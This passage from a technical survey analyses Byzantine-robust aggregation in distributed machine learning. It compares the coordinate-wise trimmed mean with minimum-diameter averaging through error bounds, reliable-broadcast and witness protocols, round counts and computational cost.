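that all of them are honest, and that the server uses $f = 1$ as a precaution. In each coordinate it receives two 0s and a 1. It drops the 1 and one of the 0s, and returns 0. The output is $(0,0,0)$.

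The true average is $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$, which is $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$ away from the output. The entries of each honest vector add up to 1, and so do the entries of every point in the triangle they form. The output's entries add up to 0, so it lies outside the triangle even though every vector is honest. The range property still holds because it only constrains each coordinate separately, and 0 is between 0 and 1.

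The same thing happens with 100 honest nodes and 100 parameters if honest node $i$ sends a 1 in coordinate $i$ and 0 everywhere else, and one Byzantine node sends the zero vector. In every coordinate, the server drops the only 1, so it again returns the zero vector. The honest average is 0.01 in each coordinate, so its length is $\sqrt{100} \times 0.01 = 0.1$.

The error in each coordinate is only 0.01, and no rule can guarantee a smaller error relative to the range of honest values there, but all 100 errors contribute to the distance between the vectors. MDA's error on the same input is at most 0.01, because it drops at most one honest vector. CWTM drops one honest entry per coordinate, and in this example those entries contain all the information the nodes sent.

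### The resilience coefficient

We can work out the largest possible error in one coordinate exactly. Let $T$ be the average of the $h - f$ largest honest values and $B$ the average of the $f$ smallest. The output is highest when all Byzantine values are at the top, and it then equals $T$. The honest average is a weighted average of $T$ and $B$, with weights $(h-f)/h$ and $f/h$, so the error is

$$T - \frac{(h-f)\,T + f B}{h} = \frac{f}{h}\,(T - B) .$$

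The same argument works at the other end. Since $T - B$ cannot exceed the honest range, the error in one dimension is at most $f/h$ times the diameter. The coefficient $f/h$ equals the lower bound for any rule and is half of MDA's $2f/h$.

For vectors with $d$ coordinates, Farhadkhani and colleagues derive the coefficient

$$\lambda = \frac{f}{n-f}\,\min\big\{\, 2\sqrt{n-f},\ \sqrt{d}\, \big\} .$$

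The $\sqrt{d}$ comes from adding up the squared errors of $d$ coordinates, in each of which the honest values span at most $\Delta$. The other term limits the growth with $d$. Vectors at most $\Delta$ apart can't have a range of $\Delta$ in every coordinate unless there are many of them, because each can be far from the others in only a few coordinates. With 100 honest nodes, the factor is at most 20, even for a million parameters.

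By this formula, CWTM has a smaller coefficient than MDA in up to three dimensions and the same one in four. It looks much worse for large models, where $\lambda$ is 0.2 for CWTM and 0.02 for MDA with 101 nodes, one of them Byzantine.

The formula exaggerates this difference, though. When $T - B$ is large, many honest values have to be far from their average. The variance $s_k^2$ of the honest values in coordinate $k$ is at least the part due to the gap between the two groups:

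$$s_k^2 \ \ge\ \frac{f\,(h-f)}{h^2}\,(T-B)^2 .$$

Combining this with the exact error above gives a squared error of at most $\frac{f}{h-f}\, s_k^2$. Adding up all the coordinates, we get

$$\| \mathrm{CWTM} - \bar{x} \|^2 \ \le\ \frac{f}{n-2f} \cdot \frac{1}{h} \sum_{j \text{ honest}} \| x_j - \bar{x} \|^2 .$$

The dimension doesn't appear in this bound. In the earlier terminology, CWTM is $(f,\kappa)$-robust with $\kappa = f/(n-2f)$, which is the lowest value any rule can have. So no rule has a better worst case than CWTM if we measure the spread of the honest vectors by their variance.

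The average squared distance from the mean is at most $\frac{h-1}{2h}\Delta^2$, so the bound also gives a new coefficient in terms of the diameter:

$$\lambda \ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{f\,(h-1)}{2h\,(h-f)}} .$$

For one Byzantine node and 100 honest ones, this is 0.071. The example with 100 parameters reaches it exactly, since the error there is 0.1 and the diameter is $\sqrt{2}$. Similar examples, with one coordinate for every group of $f$ honest nodes, reach it for larger $f$. The bound is therefore the true worst case when there are enough coordinates. For 101 nodes and a large model, the coefficients are:

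| Byzantine nodes $f$ | Lower limit $f/h$ | MDA | CWTM, published formula | CWTM, bound from the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 2.10 | 0.25 |
| 33 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 8.00 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 1.96 | 14.0 | 4.95 |

MDA is more accurate in the worst case when few nodes are Byzantine. When roughly 13% to 46% of nodes are Byzantine, CWTM has the smaller coefficient in any dimension. When the fraction is close to one half, CWTM keeps only one or two values per coordinate, and MDA is again more accurate in the worst case.

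The coefficient also affects the earlier bound on training time, through the term $\frac{1}{h} + \lambda^2 h$. With one Byzantine node among 101, this term is 0.05 for MDA, 4.01 for CWTM with the published coefficient, and 0.51 for CWTM with the smaller one. The smaller coefficient therefore reduces the number of steps required by the guarantee for CWTM from about eighty times the number for MDA to about ten times.

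Dong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning*, also give a bound that doesn't depend on the dimension. They write $\alpha = b/n$ for the fraction of nodes that are Byzantine and measure the spread by $\zeta$, the largest distance between an honest vector and the honest average. Their bound on CWTM's error is $C_\alpha \zeta$, with $C_\alpha$ of the order of

$$\frac{\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}}{1-2\alpha} .$$

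In the same notation, the bound from the variance is $\sqrt{\alpha/(1-2\alpha)}$ times the root-mean-square distance, which is at most $\zeta$. This bound and the previous one are almost equal when $\alpha$ is small. For $\alpha = 0.1$, the previous bound gives 0.375 and this one gives 0.354. Both approach 0 as the proportion of liars approaches 0.

If the honest nodes have different data, none of these bounds shrinks with longer training. Dong and colleagues show this with two honest nodes whose losses are $\frac12(w-1)^2$ and $\frac12(w+1)^2$. (They use the geometric median, but for three numbers it returns the middle one, as CWTM does.) The average loss is smallest at $w = 0$. Suppose training starts at $w = 1$ and each node sends its updated parameter. The first node is at its minimum and sends 1, the second sends something lower, and the Byzantine node sends 1. The middle value is 1,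 so the parameter never moves. The gradient of the average loss there is 1, half the difference between the two nodes' gradients. Since $f/h = \frac12$, no other rule could guarantee a smaller gradient.

### Error rates when the data are random samples

The bounds so far hold for any honest vectors. For vectors that come from random samples, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) showed in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* how fast the error of CWTM and the coordinate-wise median on a trusted server shrinks as the amount of data grows.

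In their notation, which is easy to misread, $n$ is the number of samples on each machine and $m$ is the number of machines. A fraction $\alpha$ of the machines is Byzantine, and the server trims a fraction $\beta$ of the values at each end. The rest of this section uses the same notation unless otherwise noted.

They assume that all honest machines draw their samples independently from one distribution and keep the same samples throughout training. The loss has to be smooth, and the parameters have to stay in a bounded convex region. For CWTM, every partial derivative of the loss must also be *sub-exponential*, which means that the probability of a large deviation falls at least exponentially with its size. If $\beta \ge \alpha$ and $\beta$ is at most a constant multiple of $\alpha$, the error is of the order of

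$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}} ,$$

up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the dimension.

The range property explains both terms. Consider one coordinate. Suppose that the average over all honest machines is within $t$ of the true gradient, and that every single honest machine is within $s$ of it. Any surviving Byzantine value lies between two honest ones, so it is also within $s$. At most $\alpha m$ such values survive, and the server drops at most $2\beta m$ honest values. The trimmed mean is therefore off by at most

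$$\frac{t + 3\beta s}{1-2\beta} .$$

A single machine averages $n$ samples, so $s$ is of the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$. All the machines together average about $nm$ samples, so $t$ is of the order of $1/\sqrt{nm}$.

Suppose that 100 machines have 10,000 samples each and five of them are Byzantine. If we ignore constants, the attack adds 0.0005 to the error and sampling noise adds 0.001. The two terms would be equal with ten Byzantine machines, which is the square root of the total number of machines. Adding machines while keeping the same fraction Byzantine reduces only the sampling noise, but giving each machine more data also reduces the effect of the attack.

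If the expected loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at some minimum rate in every direction, the distance from the best parameters shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches this order. Yin and colleagues prove a similar bound for other convex losses, on how far the loss stays above its minimum, and for non-convex losses, on the smallest gradient norm reached during training. They also show that no algorithm can improve on the dependence on $\alpha$, $n$ and $m$ for strongly convex losses, since even estimating the mean of a normal distribution has an error of at least this order.

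The coordinate-wise median has an additional error term of $1/n$. Averages of few samples can have a skewed distribution, whose median differs from its mean, and adding machines doesn't remove this difference. With 10,000 phones that hold 100 samples each, $1/n$ is 0.01, ten times the sampling noise of 0.001. The median reaches the optimal rate only when each machine has at least about as many samples as there are machines. However, it requires only that the derivatives have bounded variance and skewness, not that they be sub-exponential, and it can be computed without $\alpha$.

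Yin and colleagues tested both rules on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The Byzantine machines computed real gradients, but on data in which they had replaced every label $y$ with $9 - y$. The table gives the accuracy in per cent on test images:

| Model | Machines (Byzantine) | Mean, no attack | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 40 (2) | 88.0 | 76.8 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
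| Convolutional network | 10 (1) | 94.3 | 77.3 | 87.4 | 90.7 |

Both rules recovered most of the lost accuracy, and neither was better on both models. The test was fairly mild because the Byzantine machines didn't adapt their messages to the rule.

### The missing factor for the dimension

Yin and colleagues' full bound for CWTM multiplies both terms by $d$, the number of parameters. One factor of $\sqrt{d}$ comes from adding up the errors of the coordinates. The other comes from reusing the same samples in every round, which makes the parameters depend on the samples, so the proof has to cover all possible parameter vectors at once. In the lower limit, the attack term has no factor of $d$ and the sampling noise has only a factor of $\sqrt{d}$. For a million parameters, the bound on the attack term is therefore a million times the lower limit. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their bound's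 dependence on $d$ may not be optimal.

Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Communication-efficient Byzantine-robust distributed learning with statistical guarantee*, combined the same two rules with a method that needs fewer rounds. They write the dimension out, as $p$, and their rates are

$$\frac{p}{\sqrt{n}}\Big(\alpha + \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\Big) \ \text{ for CWTM} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\Big(\alpha + \frac{\sqrt{p}}{\sqrt{m}}\Big) + \frac{1}{n} \ \text{ for the median.}$$

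This comparison seems to favour the median in large models because it leaves out a constant in the median's bound from the 2018 analysis, the standard deviation of the whole gradient. If every coordinate has noise of variance 1, this standard deviation is $\sqrt{d}$, so the dimension affects the attack term for the median too.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, make this criticism and also object that the assumptions about tails and skewness are hard to verify and may not hold in practice. They assume only that the gradient's variance in any single direction is at most $\sigma^2$. Under this assumption, with one sample per machine, the error of CWTM, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median can be at least of order $\sigma\sqrt{\alpha d}$. Other estimators achieve an error of order $\sigma\sqrt{\alpha}$ if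 there are enough machines.

An example shows where the $\sqrt{\alpha d}$ comes from. Suppose each honest coordinate is independently 10 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 0.1 and its variance is about 1. A server that trims 1% at each end removes nearly all the 10s, so its output is off by about 0.1 in each coordinate. With 10,000 coordinates, the total error is about $0.1 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 10$. An estimator with error of order $\sqrt{\alpha}$ would be off by roughly 0.1 in total.

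This is consistent with the finding that CWTM has the best possible $\kappa$, because $\kappa$ is defined by comparing the error with the total variance over all coordinates, which is about 10,000 here, while Zhu and colleagues compare it with the largest variance in any one direction, which is about 1. The second kind of guarantee is much stronger when the noise is spread evenly over many coordinates. The sub-exponential assumption improves $\sqrt{\alpha}$ to $\alpha$, because it keeps honest values in the outer 1% from being very far from the others, but it doesn't remove the $\sqrt{d}$.

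One of the better estimators is filtering, which looks for a direction in which the received vectors vary suspiciously much and removes or down-weights the vectors responsible. With $n$ samples per machine, Zhu and colleagues give these rates for strongly convex losses, up to logarithmic factors:

| Method | Error | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|
| CWTM | $\sqrt{\alpha d/n + d^2/(nm)}$ | 1/2 |
| Filtering | $\sqrt{\alpha/n + d^2/(nm)}$ | 1/2 |
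| Filtering after averaging random groups | $\sqrt{\alpha/n + d/(nm)}$ | not determined |
| Lower limit | $\sqrt{\alpha/n + d/(nm)}$ | 1/2 |

With filtering, the attack term no longer depends on the dimension $d$, and first averaging the vectors in random groups also improves the sampling term. However, the computation in these versions grows with the cube of $d$, which makes them infeasible for a million parameters. Zhu and colleagues point to faster variants whose computation would grow about as slowly as that of CWTM.

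### Choosing how much to trim

The server has to choose the trimming level without knowing how many nodes are Byzantine, and the two possible mistakes have very different consequences.

If it trims too little, the guarantee disappears. In the example with seven values, suppose the server expects one liar but there are two, who send 50 and 60. It drops 2 and 60, keeps the 50 and returns 14.6, which is above every honest value. If the liars send larger numbers, the output grows without limit. A server that trims $f$ values at each end is therefore as exposed to $f + 1$ colluding liars as a plain mean is to one. (The liars do have to push in the same direction. If one sends 60 and the other $-60$, trimming one value at each end removes both.)

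Trimming too much does limited damage. The range property still holds as long as any values remain, but the server drops more honest values, which reduces precision and can introduce bias. For normally distributed values, trimming all the way down to the median increases the variance by about 57%, so the server would need about 57% more machines to compensate.

The bias appears when the honest values are skewed. Suppose many machines, all honest, each send one value from an exponential distribution with mean 1. Trimming 1% at each end gives about 0.96, trimming 5% gives 0.89, and the median is 0.69. Adding machines doesn't reduce this bias, but having each machine average more samples does, because averages of many samples have a nearly symmetric distribution.

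It is therefore safer to set $\beta$ too high than too low. Yin and colleagues require only that $\beta$ be an upper bound on $\alpha$, and trimming two or three times the true share of Byzantine workers doesn't change the order of the error. But their bound contains the factor $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the gap between $\beta$ and one half. Raising $\beta$ from 10% to 45% makes this factor eight times as large, in addition to the direct effect of the larger $\beta$.

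## Coordinate-wise trimmed mean without a trusted server

The range property still holds when each node computes its own trimmed mean, whatever the other nodes receive. Agreement is harder, because a Byzantine node can send different values to different receivers and keep the honest nodes' results from converging. If the nodes first use a protocol that prevents such inconsistent messages and makes them wait until they have enough vectors in common, repeated trimming brings the honest nodes to agreement whenever $n \ge 3f + 1$. No asynchronous method can tolerate more Byzantine nodes.

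### A different value for each receiver

Suppose $n = 5$ and $f = 1$, the vectors have one coordinate, and the honest nodes hold 0, 0, 1 and 1. Each node waits for four values, including its own, drops the largest and the smallest, and averages the other two.

The Byzantine node sends 0 to the two nodes at 0, and the adversary delays one of the two 1s sent to each of them. Each receives 0, 0, 0 and 1, trims the smallest and largest values, and stays at 0. The Byzantine node sends 1 to the two nodes at 1, and the adversary delays one of the 0s sent to each, so they receive 0, 1, 1 and 1 and stay at 1. No honest node has moved, so the same attack works in every later round. *Optimal Resilience Asynchronous Approximate Agreement* (Abraham, Amit and Dolev, 2005) describes this attack for any $n = 4f + 1$.

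In *approximate agreement*, each node starts with a number, and the honest nodes must end within some $\varepsilon$ of one another, inside the range of the honest starting values. *Reaching Approximate Agreement* (Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, 1986) introduced the problem, along with a protocol that trims and averages over many rounds. On an asynchronous network, the protocol needs $n \ge 5f + 1$ because the values held by two honest nodes can differ in up to $2f$ places, $f$ because of conflicting lies and $f$ because of delays. Each node has $n - 3f$ values left after trimming, and this number must be greater than $2f$.

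In their August 2020 abstract, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues claimed a better threshold for an asynchronous method based on the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, which needed only $n \ge 4f + 1$ and no signatures. They listed it separately from a method based on reliable broadcast. The five-node example contradicts this claim, at least for nodes that simply trim the first $n - f$ vectors they receive. The later abstract no longer lists the method.

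### Reliable broadcast

The version of reliable broadcast by Abraham and colleagues works as follows for each sender in each round:

1. The sender sends its vector to every node.
2. A node that receives a vector directly from the sender forwards it to everyone, unless it has already forwarded a vector for this sender in this round.
3. A node that receives the same vector from $f + 1$ different nodes also forwards it, under the same condition. At least one of those nodes is honest.
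4. A node *accepts* the vector once $n - f$ different nodes have sent it.

Two honest nodes can't accept different vectors from the same sender. Suppose one of them has accepted $u$. Then at least $n - f$ nodes sent it $u$, and at least $n - 2f \ge f + 1$ of those are honest. Each honest node forwards only one vector per sender and round, so at most $n - (f+1)$ nodes could send a different vector $v$, one fewer than the $n - f$ needed to accept it. Byzantine nodes also can't get a forged vector accepted in an honest node's name, because at most $f$ nodes would forward it.

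A Byzantine node can still choose any vector, but it has to commit to one. Suppose it commits to 0 in the example with five nodes. The nodes at 0 may still accept 0, 0, 0 and 1 and stay at 0. However, the nodes at 1 can no longer get a third 1. They accept two 0s and two 1s and move to 0.5, so the disagreement halves.

This is enough when $n \ge 4f + 1$. If two honest nodes each accept $n - f$ vectors, their sets can now differ only in which senders they include, so each node has at most $f$ vectors that the other lacks.

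### Witnesses

With $n = 3f + 1$, reliable broadcast alone isn't enough. Abraham and colleagues give an example with four nodes that hold 0, 0, 1 and 1, one of which is Byzantine. The adversary delays messages so that every node holding 0 accepts 0, 0 and 1, while every node holding 1 accepts 0, 1 and 1. Trimming then leaves each node with only the value it already held. The Byzantine node sends every node the same value, but the two groups have only two accepted values in common.

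The *witness* mechanism increases the overlap by making nodes wait a little longer:

1. Whenever a node accepts a vector, it reports this to all the others. The network delivers its reports in the order in which it sent them.
2. Node $x$ becomes a witness for node $p$ once $x$ has reported $n - f$ accepted vectors and $p$ has accepted the same ones.
3. Node $p$ continues to accept vectors until it has $n - f$ witnesses. It then trims everything it has accepted.

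Any two honest nodes $p$ and $r$ now have at least $q = n - f$ accepted vectors in common, which is the most a node can safely wait for. Each has $n - f$ witnesses among the $n$ nodes, so they share at least $n - 2f \ge f + 1$ witnesses, at least one of which is honest. That witness sent the same reports in the same order to both, so $p$ and $r$ have both accepted the first $n - f$ vectors it reported.

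With four nodes, any two honest nodes therefore share at least three vectors. If one of them accepts 0, 0 and 1, the other accepts either the same three or all four. In the second case it returns 0.5, and the disagreement is again only half as large.

The mechanism must also ensure that nodes don't wait forever. If one honest node accepts a vector, every other honest node must eventually accept it too, because a node that doesn't may never get enough witnesses. The progress proof by Abraham and colleagues relies on this property, but the four steps of their broadcast don't ensure it. With four nodes, a liar can send $u$ to two honest nodes and $v$ to the third. The first two can accept $u$ because the liar supports it. The third has already forwarded $v$, so it won't forward $u$, and it may receive $u$ from only two nodes when it needs three.

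Bracha's reliable broadcast, from the 1980s, adds a confirmation step after forwarding so that if one honest node accepts a vector, all honest nodes eventually do. A node confirms a vector when enough nodes have forwarded it or when $f + 1$ nodes have confirmed it, and accepts the vector after $2f + 1$ confirmations. At least $f + 1$ of these come from honest nodes and eventually reach everybody, so all honest nodes confirm and then accept.

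### Why the spread shrinks in every coordinate

In each round of the full protocol, every node reliably broadcasts its current vector, accepts vectors until it has enough witnesses, and replaces its own vector with the trimmed mean of the vectors it accepted.

Consider one coordinate, and let $\delta$ be the difference between its largest and smallest honest values at the start of the round. Two honest nodes A and B share at least $n - f$ accepted vectors. Suppose A has also accepted vectors from $a$ senders that B lacks, and B from $b$ senders that A lacks. There are only $n$ senders, so $a + b \le f$.

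*Trimming doesn't increase the number of differences.* Each of A's extra values either survives or takes one of the $f$ trimmed places at one end, in which case one shared value that A would otherwise have trimmed may survive. Each extra sender therefore adds at most one difference, so at most $a$ of A's surviving senders are missing from B's. By the same argument, at most $b$ of B's are missing from A's. The two surviving sets differ in at most $f$ senders in total.

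Suppose A has accepted at least as many vectors as B, and let $m$ be the number of values that A keeps. Its average gives each of them a weight of $1/m$. At least $m - a$ of these values also survive at B, where their weight is at least as large. The two averages therefore have a total weight of at least $(m-a)/m$ in common, which cancels when we subtract them. The rest, at most $a/m$, consists of values that are at most $\delta$ apart, because every surviving value lies in the honest range. Since $m \ge n - 3f + a$ and $a \le f$, the averages differ by at most

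$$\frac{a}{n - 3f + a}\,\delta \ \le\ \frac{f}{n-2f}\,\delta .$$

The last factor is below 1 exactly when $n > 3f$. With one Byzantine node, it is $1/2$ for four nodes, $1/5$ for seven and $1/99$ for 101. The corresponding factor for minimum-diameter averaging with seven nodes is $4/5$.

An attacker can reach the limit. Suppose there are seven nodes, and B accepts five 0s and one 1, while A accepts the same six values and another 1. After trimming, B keeps only 0s and returns 0, while A keeps four 0s and one 1 and returns 0.2.

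The same argument explains the earlier thresholds. On an asynchronous network, the factors and thresholds are:

| Protection against conflicting messages and delays | Spread left after one round, at most | Shrinks when |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2f/(n-3f)$ | $n \ge 5f+1$ |
| Reliable broadcast | $f/(n-3f)$ | $n \ge 4f+1$ |
| Reliable broadcast and witnesses | $f/(n-2f)$ | $n \ge 3f+1$ |

Abraham and colleagues use the trimmed midpoint instead of the trimmed mean. The midpoint halves the spread in every round regardless of $n$, which is a faster guarantee than the trimmed mean's when $n < 4f$. With 101 nodes, 33 of them Byzantine, each round of the trimmed mean may leave 94% of the spread. But, as with a trusted server, the midpoint can end much further from the honest average than the trimmed mean.

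### The distance between vectors can still grow

The diameter can grow even when the spread shrinks in every coordinate, because two nodes' outputs can differ in all coordinates at once, while any two of the original honest vectors differed in only some of them.

In this example, there are 16 nodes, five of them Byzantine, and the vectors have 11 coordinates. The first honest vector has a 1 in positions 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9 and a 0 elsewhere. Shifting this pattern by one position at a time, with the last entry moving to the front, gives the other ten honest vectors. Any two honest vectors have exactly two 1s in common, so they differ in six positions and are $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.45$ apart.

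Each of the five Byzantine nodes broadcasts a vector of 11 ones. Suppose node A accepts all 16 vectors, while node B accepts only the 11 honest vectors.

- In each coordinate, B has six 0s and five 1s. It drops five values at each end, and the one that remains is a 0. Its output is the zero vector.
- In each coordinate, A has six 0s and ten 1s. It keeps one 0 and five 1s, so its output is $5/6$ in every coordinate.

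The outputs are $\frac{5}{6}\sqrt{11} \approx 2.76$ apart, so the honest diameter has grown by about 13%, even though the spread in every coordinate has fallen from 1 to at most $5/6$.

The proof therefore uses the *coordinate-wise diameter*, which combines the spreads $\delta_k$ of the individual coordinates:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{cw}} = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{d} \delta_k^2}, \qquad \delta_k = \max_{i,j \text{ honest}} \big| x^{(i)}_k - x^{(j)}_k \big| .$$

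It is the diagonal of the smallest axis-aligned box containing the honest vectors. It shrinks by the factor $f/(n-2f)$ in every round because each $\delta_k$ does. In the example, it falls from 3.32 to at most 2.76.

The diagonal is never shorter than the ordinary diameter and at most $2\sqrt{h}$ times as long. To prove the upper bound, let any honest vector be the reference point. In each coordinate, the spread is at most twice the largest deviation from that point, so its square is at most four times the sum of the squared deviations. Summing over coordinates bounds $\Delta_{\mathrm{cw}}^2$ by four times the sum of the squared distances from the reference point. There are at most $h$ such distances, each at most $\Delta$, so $\Delta_{\mathrm{cw}}^2 \le 4h\Delta^2$. The factor $2\sqrt{h}$ depends on the number of nodes, not on the number of parameters.

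Some other rules shrink the ordinary diameter directly, but they require a stricter condition on $n$. *Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead* (2022) assumes $n > 5f$ and analyses a different averaging rule that reduces the diameter by the factor $3f/(n-2f)$ per round.

### The number of rounds

To guarantee $N$ halvings of the ordinary diameter, the nodes have to shrink the coordinate-wise diameter by an additional factor of $2\sqrt{h}$. It is enough to run

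$$T = \left\lceil \frac{N + 1 + \tfrac12 \log_2 h}{\log_2 \frac{n-2f}{f}} \right\rceil$$

rounds. For ten halvings with one Byzantine node, this takes 12 rounds with four nodes, six with seven and three with 101. The additional factor accounts for only one of the rounds with seven nodes, and one with 101.

The cruder estimate that gave 35 and eight rounds for minimum-diameter averaging gives

$$\left\lceil \frac{(N+1)\ln 2 + \tfrac12 \ln h}{\tilde\varepsilon} \right\rceil, \qquad \tilde\varepsilon = \frac{n-3f}{n-2f},$$

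which is 11 for both seven and 101 nodes. Close to the limit of $3f + 1$, the number of rounds can be much larger. With 101 nodes and 33 Byzantine ones, even the sharper formula requires 166. Each round also takes more messages than a plain exchange.

The nodes can compute $T$ in advance because averaging agreement only requires them to reduce their disagreement by a given factor. Approximate agreement sets an absolute target $\varepsilon$, so the nodes must first estimate how far apart they are. In the asynchronous protocol of Dolev and colleagues, a Byzantine node could send an extreme value to make this estimate, and therefore the running time, as large as it wanted. Abraham and colleagues prevent this by adding an opening round in which every node broadcasts the values it has collected. The other nodes ignore this broadcast unless they have accepted the same values.

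### The averaging constant

Repeating minimum-diameter averaging can move the honest average further in every round, whereas with the trimmed mean, a limit on the movement in the first round also limits it in all later rounds.

In any one coordinate of the first round, a node may miss the $f$ smallest honest values because of delays, while the $f$ Byzantine values are the largest it receives. It then trims the Byzantine values from the top and the next $f$ honest values from the bottom. The remaining values are the $h - 2f$ largest honest ones, and their average $A$ is the highest result that any honest node can get. In the second round, all the honest nodes' values are at most $A$, so the range property keeps their outputs at or below $A$. The same holds in every later round.

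The honest average is lower than $A$ because it also includes the $2f$ smallest honest values. If $B$ is their average, the difference is

$$A - \bar{x} = \frac{2f}{h}\,(A - B) \ \le\ \frac{2f}{h}\,\delta ,$$

and the same limit applies in the downward direction. In one dimension, the averaging constant is therefore $2f/h$, which is the lowest that any asynchronous protocol can have.

For vectors, combining the coordinates gives an error of at most $\frac{2f}{h}\Delta_{\mathrm{cw}}$. Since $\Delta_{\mathrm{cw}} \le 2\sqrt{h}\,\Delta$, this leads to the constant that El-Mhamdi and colleagues give,

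$$C = \frac{2f}{h} \cdot 2\sqrt{h} = \frac{4f}{\sqrt{h}} .$$

With one Byzantine node, $C$ is about 1.63 for seven nodes and 0.40 for 101. Minimum-diameter averaging has a worse guarantee at $n = 7$, where its constant is 2.67, but a better one at $n = 101$, where its constant is 0.031, 13 times smaller. If the nodes have different data and $K = 5$, the bound $CK$ on the final gradient norm is about 8.2 with seven nodes and 2.0 with 101.

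As with a trusted server, the published constant is too pessimistic. The variance argument used there works here with $2f$ in place of $f$. In each coordinate, it limits the squared error to $\frac{2f}{h-2f}$ times the variance of the honest values. Adding up the coordinates and converting variance to diameter gives

$$C \ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{f\,(h-1)}{h\,(h-2f)}} .$$

The guarantees for one Byzantine node on an asynchronous network are:

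| Nodes $n$ | Lower limit $2f/h$ | Minimum-diameter averaging | Trimmed mean, $4f/\sqrt{h}$ | Trimmed mean, bound from the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.67 | none | 2.31 | 0.82 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 2.67 | 1.63 | 0.46 |
| 13 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 1.15 | 0.30 |
| 21 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| 101 | 0.02 | 0.031 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

By the published constants, the trimmed mean is better than minimum-diameter averaging only with seven nodes and in the smaller networks where minimum-diameter averaging has no guarantee. With the bound from the variance, the trimmed mean is better for up to 17 nodes. Its true worst case may be lower still, because the bound lets the adversary hide different honest senders in each coordinate, whereas a delayed message hides the same sender in all of them.

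### Synchronous networks

On a synchronous network, the trimmed mean can work with $n \ge 2f + 1$, the same threshold as with a trusted server. If a broadcast protocol gives all honest nodes the same $n$ vectors, they compute the same trimmed mean in one round, with the same error as with a server.

However, the nodes need digital signatures for such a broadcast when a third or more of them may be Byzantine. Ghinea and Liu-Zhang, in *SoK*, a 2026 survey of approximate agreement, put the synchronous limit at $n > 3f$ without signatures and $n > 2f$ with them. With ordinary authentication, a receiver knows who sent a message but can't prove it to anyone else. Suppose there are three nodes, A, B and C, and A claims that B sent it a 0, while B insists that it sent a 1. C can't tell which of them is lying, but a 0 signed by B would prove that B sent it.

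When $n > 3f$, synchronous nodes can send their values directly, without a special broadcast. The surviving sets then differ only because Byzantine nodes send conflicting messages. The spread again falls to at most $f/(n-2f)$ of its previous value.

Ghinea and Liu-Zhang also describe a protocol for $n > 2f$ in which a Byzantine node can withhold its value from some nodes but cannot make different nodes accept different values. If a node has $n - f + k$ values, at most $k$ of them are Byzantine, since at least $n - f$ came from honest nodes. The node therefore drops only the $k$ lowest and $k$ highest values and takes the midpoint of the rest. For example, with three nodes, the two honest ones might hold 0 and 1 while the Byzantine node sends a 1 only to the node holding 1. The node holding 0 has two values, drops none and moves to 0.5. The node holding 1 has three values, drops one at each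 end and stays at 1, so the gap between the honest nodes halves.

### Trimming in earlier learning methods

Coordinate-wise trimming was used for learning without a server before El-Mhamdi and colleagues combined it with reliable broadcast. Yang and Bajwa (2017), in *ByRDiE*, split training into a sequence of one-dimensional problems, so that the nodes update one parameter at a time. Each node collects its neighbours' values for that parameter, drops the $b$ largest and $b$ smallest, where $b$ is the assumed number of Byzantine nodes, and averages the rest with its own value. It then takes a gradient step along that parameter and exchanges values again. BRIDGE, a successor from the same group, exchanges the whole parameter vector at once and can trim all coordinates in the same step, which suits large models much better.

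These methods also work when some pairs of nodes have no direct link, provided the network meets a condition. Yang and Bajwa require that some group of at least $b + 1$ nodes still has a path to every other node after all Byzantine nodes are removed, along with any choice of up to $b$ incoming links from each remaining node. A fully connected network satisfies this if it has at least $3b + 1$ nodes. Yang and Bajwa know of no efficient way to check the condition for other networks.

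They also assume a convex loss and honest nodes that all draw their data independently from the same distribution. The second assumption compensates for a weakness of trimming. Dropping values gives the honest nodes unequal influence, so earlier one-dimensional methods could only find the minimum of some weighted average of the local losses, with weights that nobody chose. If all nodes have the same distribution and enough data, every weighted average has nearly the same minimum. BRIDGE relies on the same assumption about the data. With heterogeneous data, the minimum depends on the weights, and the guarantee of a gradient norm near $CK$ limits the harm from unequal weighting.

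## What the two rules cost in computation and messages

Minimum-diameter averaging (MDA) needs only a plain exchange of vectors, but each node then has to search for the most compact group of them. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean (CWTM) is easy to compute, but without a server it relies on broadcasts. With 100 nodes, these take about 300 times as many messages as a plain exchange. The number of Byzantine nodes determines both the size of MDA's search and the number of rounds in CWTM's broadcasts.

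### Distances, groups and sorting

For MDA, a node first computes the distance between every pair of vectors, which takes on the order of $n^2 d$ operations for $n$ vectors of $d$ coordinates. For 100 vectors with a million coordinates each, that means 4,950 distances and about 5 billion coordinate differences.

The node then looks for the most compact group. In the definition that El Mhamdi and colleagues gave for LiuBei, the rule enumerates every group of $n - f$ vectors, and there are $\binom{n}{f}$ of them:

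| Vectors $n$ | Byzantine $f$ | Groups | Time at a billion groups per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 1,140 | about a microsecond |
| 50 | 8 | $5.4 \times 10^8$ | half a second |
| 100 | 16 | $1.3 \times 10^{18}$ | 43 years |

These are the largest values of $f$ that MDA tolerates on an asynchronous network without a server. On such a network, a node searches only the $n - f$ vectors it has received. For 100 nodes, that leaves about $6 \times 10^{16}$ groups, which would take about two years to search at a billion groups per second. That rate is optimistic, because testing one group can require looking up thousands of distances.

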